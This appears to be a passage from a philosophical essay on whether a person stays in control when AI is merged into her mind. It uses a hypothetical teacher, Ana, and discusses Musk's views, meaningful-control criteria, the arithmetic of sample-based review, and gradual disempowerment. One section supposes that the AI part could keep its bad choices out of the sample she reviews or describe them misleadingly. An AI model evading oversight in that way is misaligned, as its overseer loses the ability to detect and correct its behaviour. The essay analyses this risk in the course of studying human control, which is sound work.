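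Influence inside the brain also runs both ways. Hunger and fear affect what people think about, but thinking can also calm a fear or postpone a meal. In 2019, according to Inverse, Musk himself described the cortex as trying to control the limbic system. In the later interview, he calls his habit of deleting parts from a design, despite the painful memory of past mistakes, "a cortical override to a limbic instinct". If the AI layer related to Ana's cortex as her cortex relates to her limbic system, it would sometimes override her too. Most neuroscientists also now reject Musk's simple picture of a reptile's brain with a thinking layer on top.

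Even if the analogy held, a person could be served without being in control, as a pet cat is when people work for its comfort but give it no say in whether they move house. A system that served Ana's limbic system would also be serving the wrong part of her, because it might keep her supplied with cigarettes and neglect her concern for her pupils. Lex Fridman raised a similar objection when he said that people also want to relieve suffering in the world. Musk replied that not everybody does, but he accepted that people have "higher level goals", such as his own wish to understand the universe. If those goals count, the AI has to do more than keep the limbic system happy.

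### Tracking and tracing inside one person

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked how people could have meaningful control over machines that act on their own, such as autonomous weapons and driverless cars. They drew on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility to propose two conditions for such control.

The tracking condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that what the machine does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand both what the machine can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

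Suppose Ana's artificial part plans her lessons. It tracks her reasons if it leaves a pupil's medical history out of a lesson plan because she cares about the pupil's privacy, even though she never mentioned that pupil. She doesn't have to be paying attention, so tracking suits a system that makes far more choices than she could follow. But for the same reason, tracking isn't enough for her to be the one deciding. The system that answered all her letters exactly as she would have done tracked her reasons very well, but she wasn't deciding what to write.

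Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for what it does. When the artificial part of Ana's mind resigns from a committee on her behalf, the decision traces to her if she knew roughly how it weighed her commitments and accepted that she would have to answer for the result. If only an engineer at the manufacturer understood this, the engineer might satisfy the condition instead. The system would then be under human control, but not under Ana's. That may be acceptable for an army or a car maker, but a system that is part of Ana's mind needs to track her reasons, and its decisions need to trace to her.

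### Twenty choices out of a thousand

Ana could try to stay in control by checking a sample of what the artificial part does. Suppose it makes 1,000 choices a day, and 10 of them go against her values. Each evening she reviews 20 choices at random and recognises 90 percent of the bad ones among them. A sample of 20 contains on average 20 × 10/1,000 = 0.2 bad choices, so she catches 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 a day. At that rate she catches about one bad choice every five or six days and misses about 55 others in the same period.

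The number of bad choices she catches would rise only in proportion to the number of choices she reviews. She would have to examine about 556 choices a day to catch half of the bad ones. Examining all 1,000 at a minute each would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, and she would still miss one bad choice in ten.

A faster connection wouldn't solve this. Musk estimates that people communicate less than one bit per second on average, or fewer than 86,400 bits a day. A yes or a no takes one bit, so Ana could already approve or reject all 1,000 choices with a small part of that, but she doesn't have time to understand them. An implant that let her express herself a thousand times faster would help her explain what she wanted, but it wouldn't help her judge any faster whether a choice was good.

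Sampling is more useful for finding faults than for stopping individual mistakes. If all ten bad choices come from one faulty rule, such as a tendency to put paid work before her sister, Ana needs to catch only one of them to discover the problem. She has roughly a one in six chance of doing so on any day, and about a 92 percent chance within two weeks. If she can then correct the rule, twenty reviews a day may give her a good deal of control. They would do little about rare disasters, because a single terrible choice has a 2 percent chance of being in that day's sample, and the artificial part may already have acted on it by the time she reviews it.

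It would therefore make sense for the artificial part to choose the most doubtful cases for Ana to review. If all ten bad choices were among the twenty it showed her, she would catch nine a day, fifty times as many as with random sampling. If it left them all out, she would catch none and think all was well. Her control would then depend both on the system's honesty and on its ability to recognise what she would object to, because an honest system that understood her poorly could leave out the same ten choices as a dishonest one.

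Ana could split her reviews between ten cases that the artificial part selects and ten that a separate device draws at random. If the artificial part kept every bad choice out of its ten, the random ten would still expose one about every eleven days. This works only if the artificial part can't influence the draw or misrepresent the cases. If it writes the descriptions she reads, it can make a bad choice look good, and her 90 percent success rate will fall. That rate is an assumption, and probably too high for someone reading her twentieth case at the end of a working day.

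### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control even if AI systems are honest. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over economies, cultures and states without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also depend on human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. For example, a state that needs its citizens' taxes and military service has a reason to educate them and take some notice of what they want, but it would have much less reason to do so if it lived on taxes from AI profits.

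As AI replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. The successful firms can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their economic position through politics.

Kulveit and colleagues write about societies, but much of their argument also applies to Ana's mind. While her brain does most of the thinking, the combined system has to let her sleep, eat and see her friends, because it performs badly when she is exhausted or lonely. Nobody had to design this protection, but it may disappear once her brain contributes so little that the system performs just as well when she is miserable. She may also face pressure to give up deliberate control. If the artificial part waits for her approval, she will answer parents more slowly than colleagues whose artificial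 parts don't wait, and the school may ask her to stop checking.

People also stop developing abilities they expect machines to take over. If Ana no longer practises judging which pupils need help, she will become worse at spotting the artificial part's mistakes. If her success rate fell from 90 to 45 percent, she would catch only 0.09 bad choices a day, even if she reviewed as many choices as before.

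Ana might not experience any of this as a loss. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people stay prosperous while their influence shrinks. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which have little influence within modern states even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before. Ana might likewise write better songs than ever and have very little say in where she lives. In a worse version, people resemble cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

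The argument is a forecast, and history gives some reason to doubt it. Workers' share of US national income has stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the more complex ones to people, whereas AI may be able to do nearly all of them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all rest on the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption. If Ana's system stopped improving for ten years, she would have time to learn its habits and decide what to take back.

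Ana also has an advantage over a society, because she could decide to resist on her own, while millions of people would have to coordinate. But many small updates would already have changed the mind she decides with, and the artificial part might be helping her decide.

### If the artificial part is Ana

All these checks treat the artificial part as something other than Ana. The strongest reply on behalf of merging is that this is a mistake:

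1. A person loses control of her life only if something other than her takes control of it.
2. The artificial part belongs to Ana as fully as her brain does.
3. So when the artificial part decides, Ana decides, and she hasn't lost control.

On this view, the 980 choices Ana never reviews are no more worrying than the many things everyone's brain does without conscious supervision. The ten bad choices also don't prove that someone else is in charge. People without implants snap at their pupils and break promises too, and Ana may have gone against her values more than ten times a day before she had any artificial parts.

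The reply holds only if the artificial part forms one mind with Ana's brain, belongs to her as her own way of deciding, and is free of outside control. The first two conditions are disputed. On the third, Musk, quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk*, hopes that joining people to AI will prevent intelligence from being "monopolistically held in a purely digital form by governments and large corporations". But calling the artificial part Ana doesn't free her from a corporation that can rewrite that part overnight, because the corporation would then be able to rewrite Ana herself.

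The first premise is also too strong, because a person can lose control to a part of herself. The Parkinson's patient who gambles away his savings and hates himself for it is acting on a desire that arose in his own brain, but he is not in control. So besides belonging to Ana, the artificial part must respond to what she cares about, and she would still need something like tracking and random reviews to find out whether it does.

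The reply is most convincing for replacement parts that do exactly what her old tissue did, because they leave her as much in control as before. It is much less convincing for a system that does 19 times as much processing as her intact brain and began as somebody else's product.

But it does expose a problem with giving the human part the final say. Suppose the disease spares the tissue behind Ana's craving for cigarettes, while her concern for her pupils comes to depend on artificial parts. If the human part could overrule everything else, the craving would take priority over her concern for her pupils. Keeping Ana in control would require protecting the parts that support her values, whatever they were made of.
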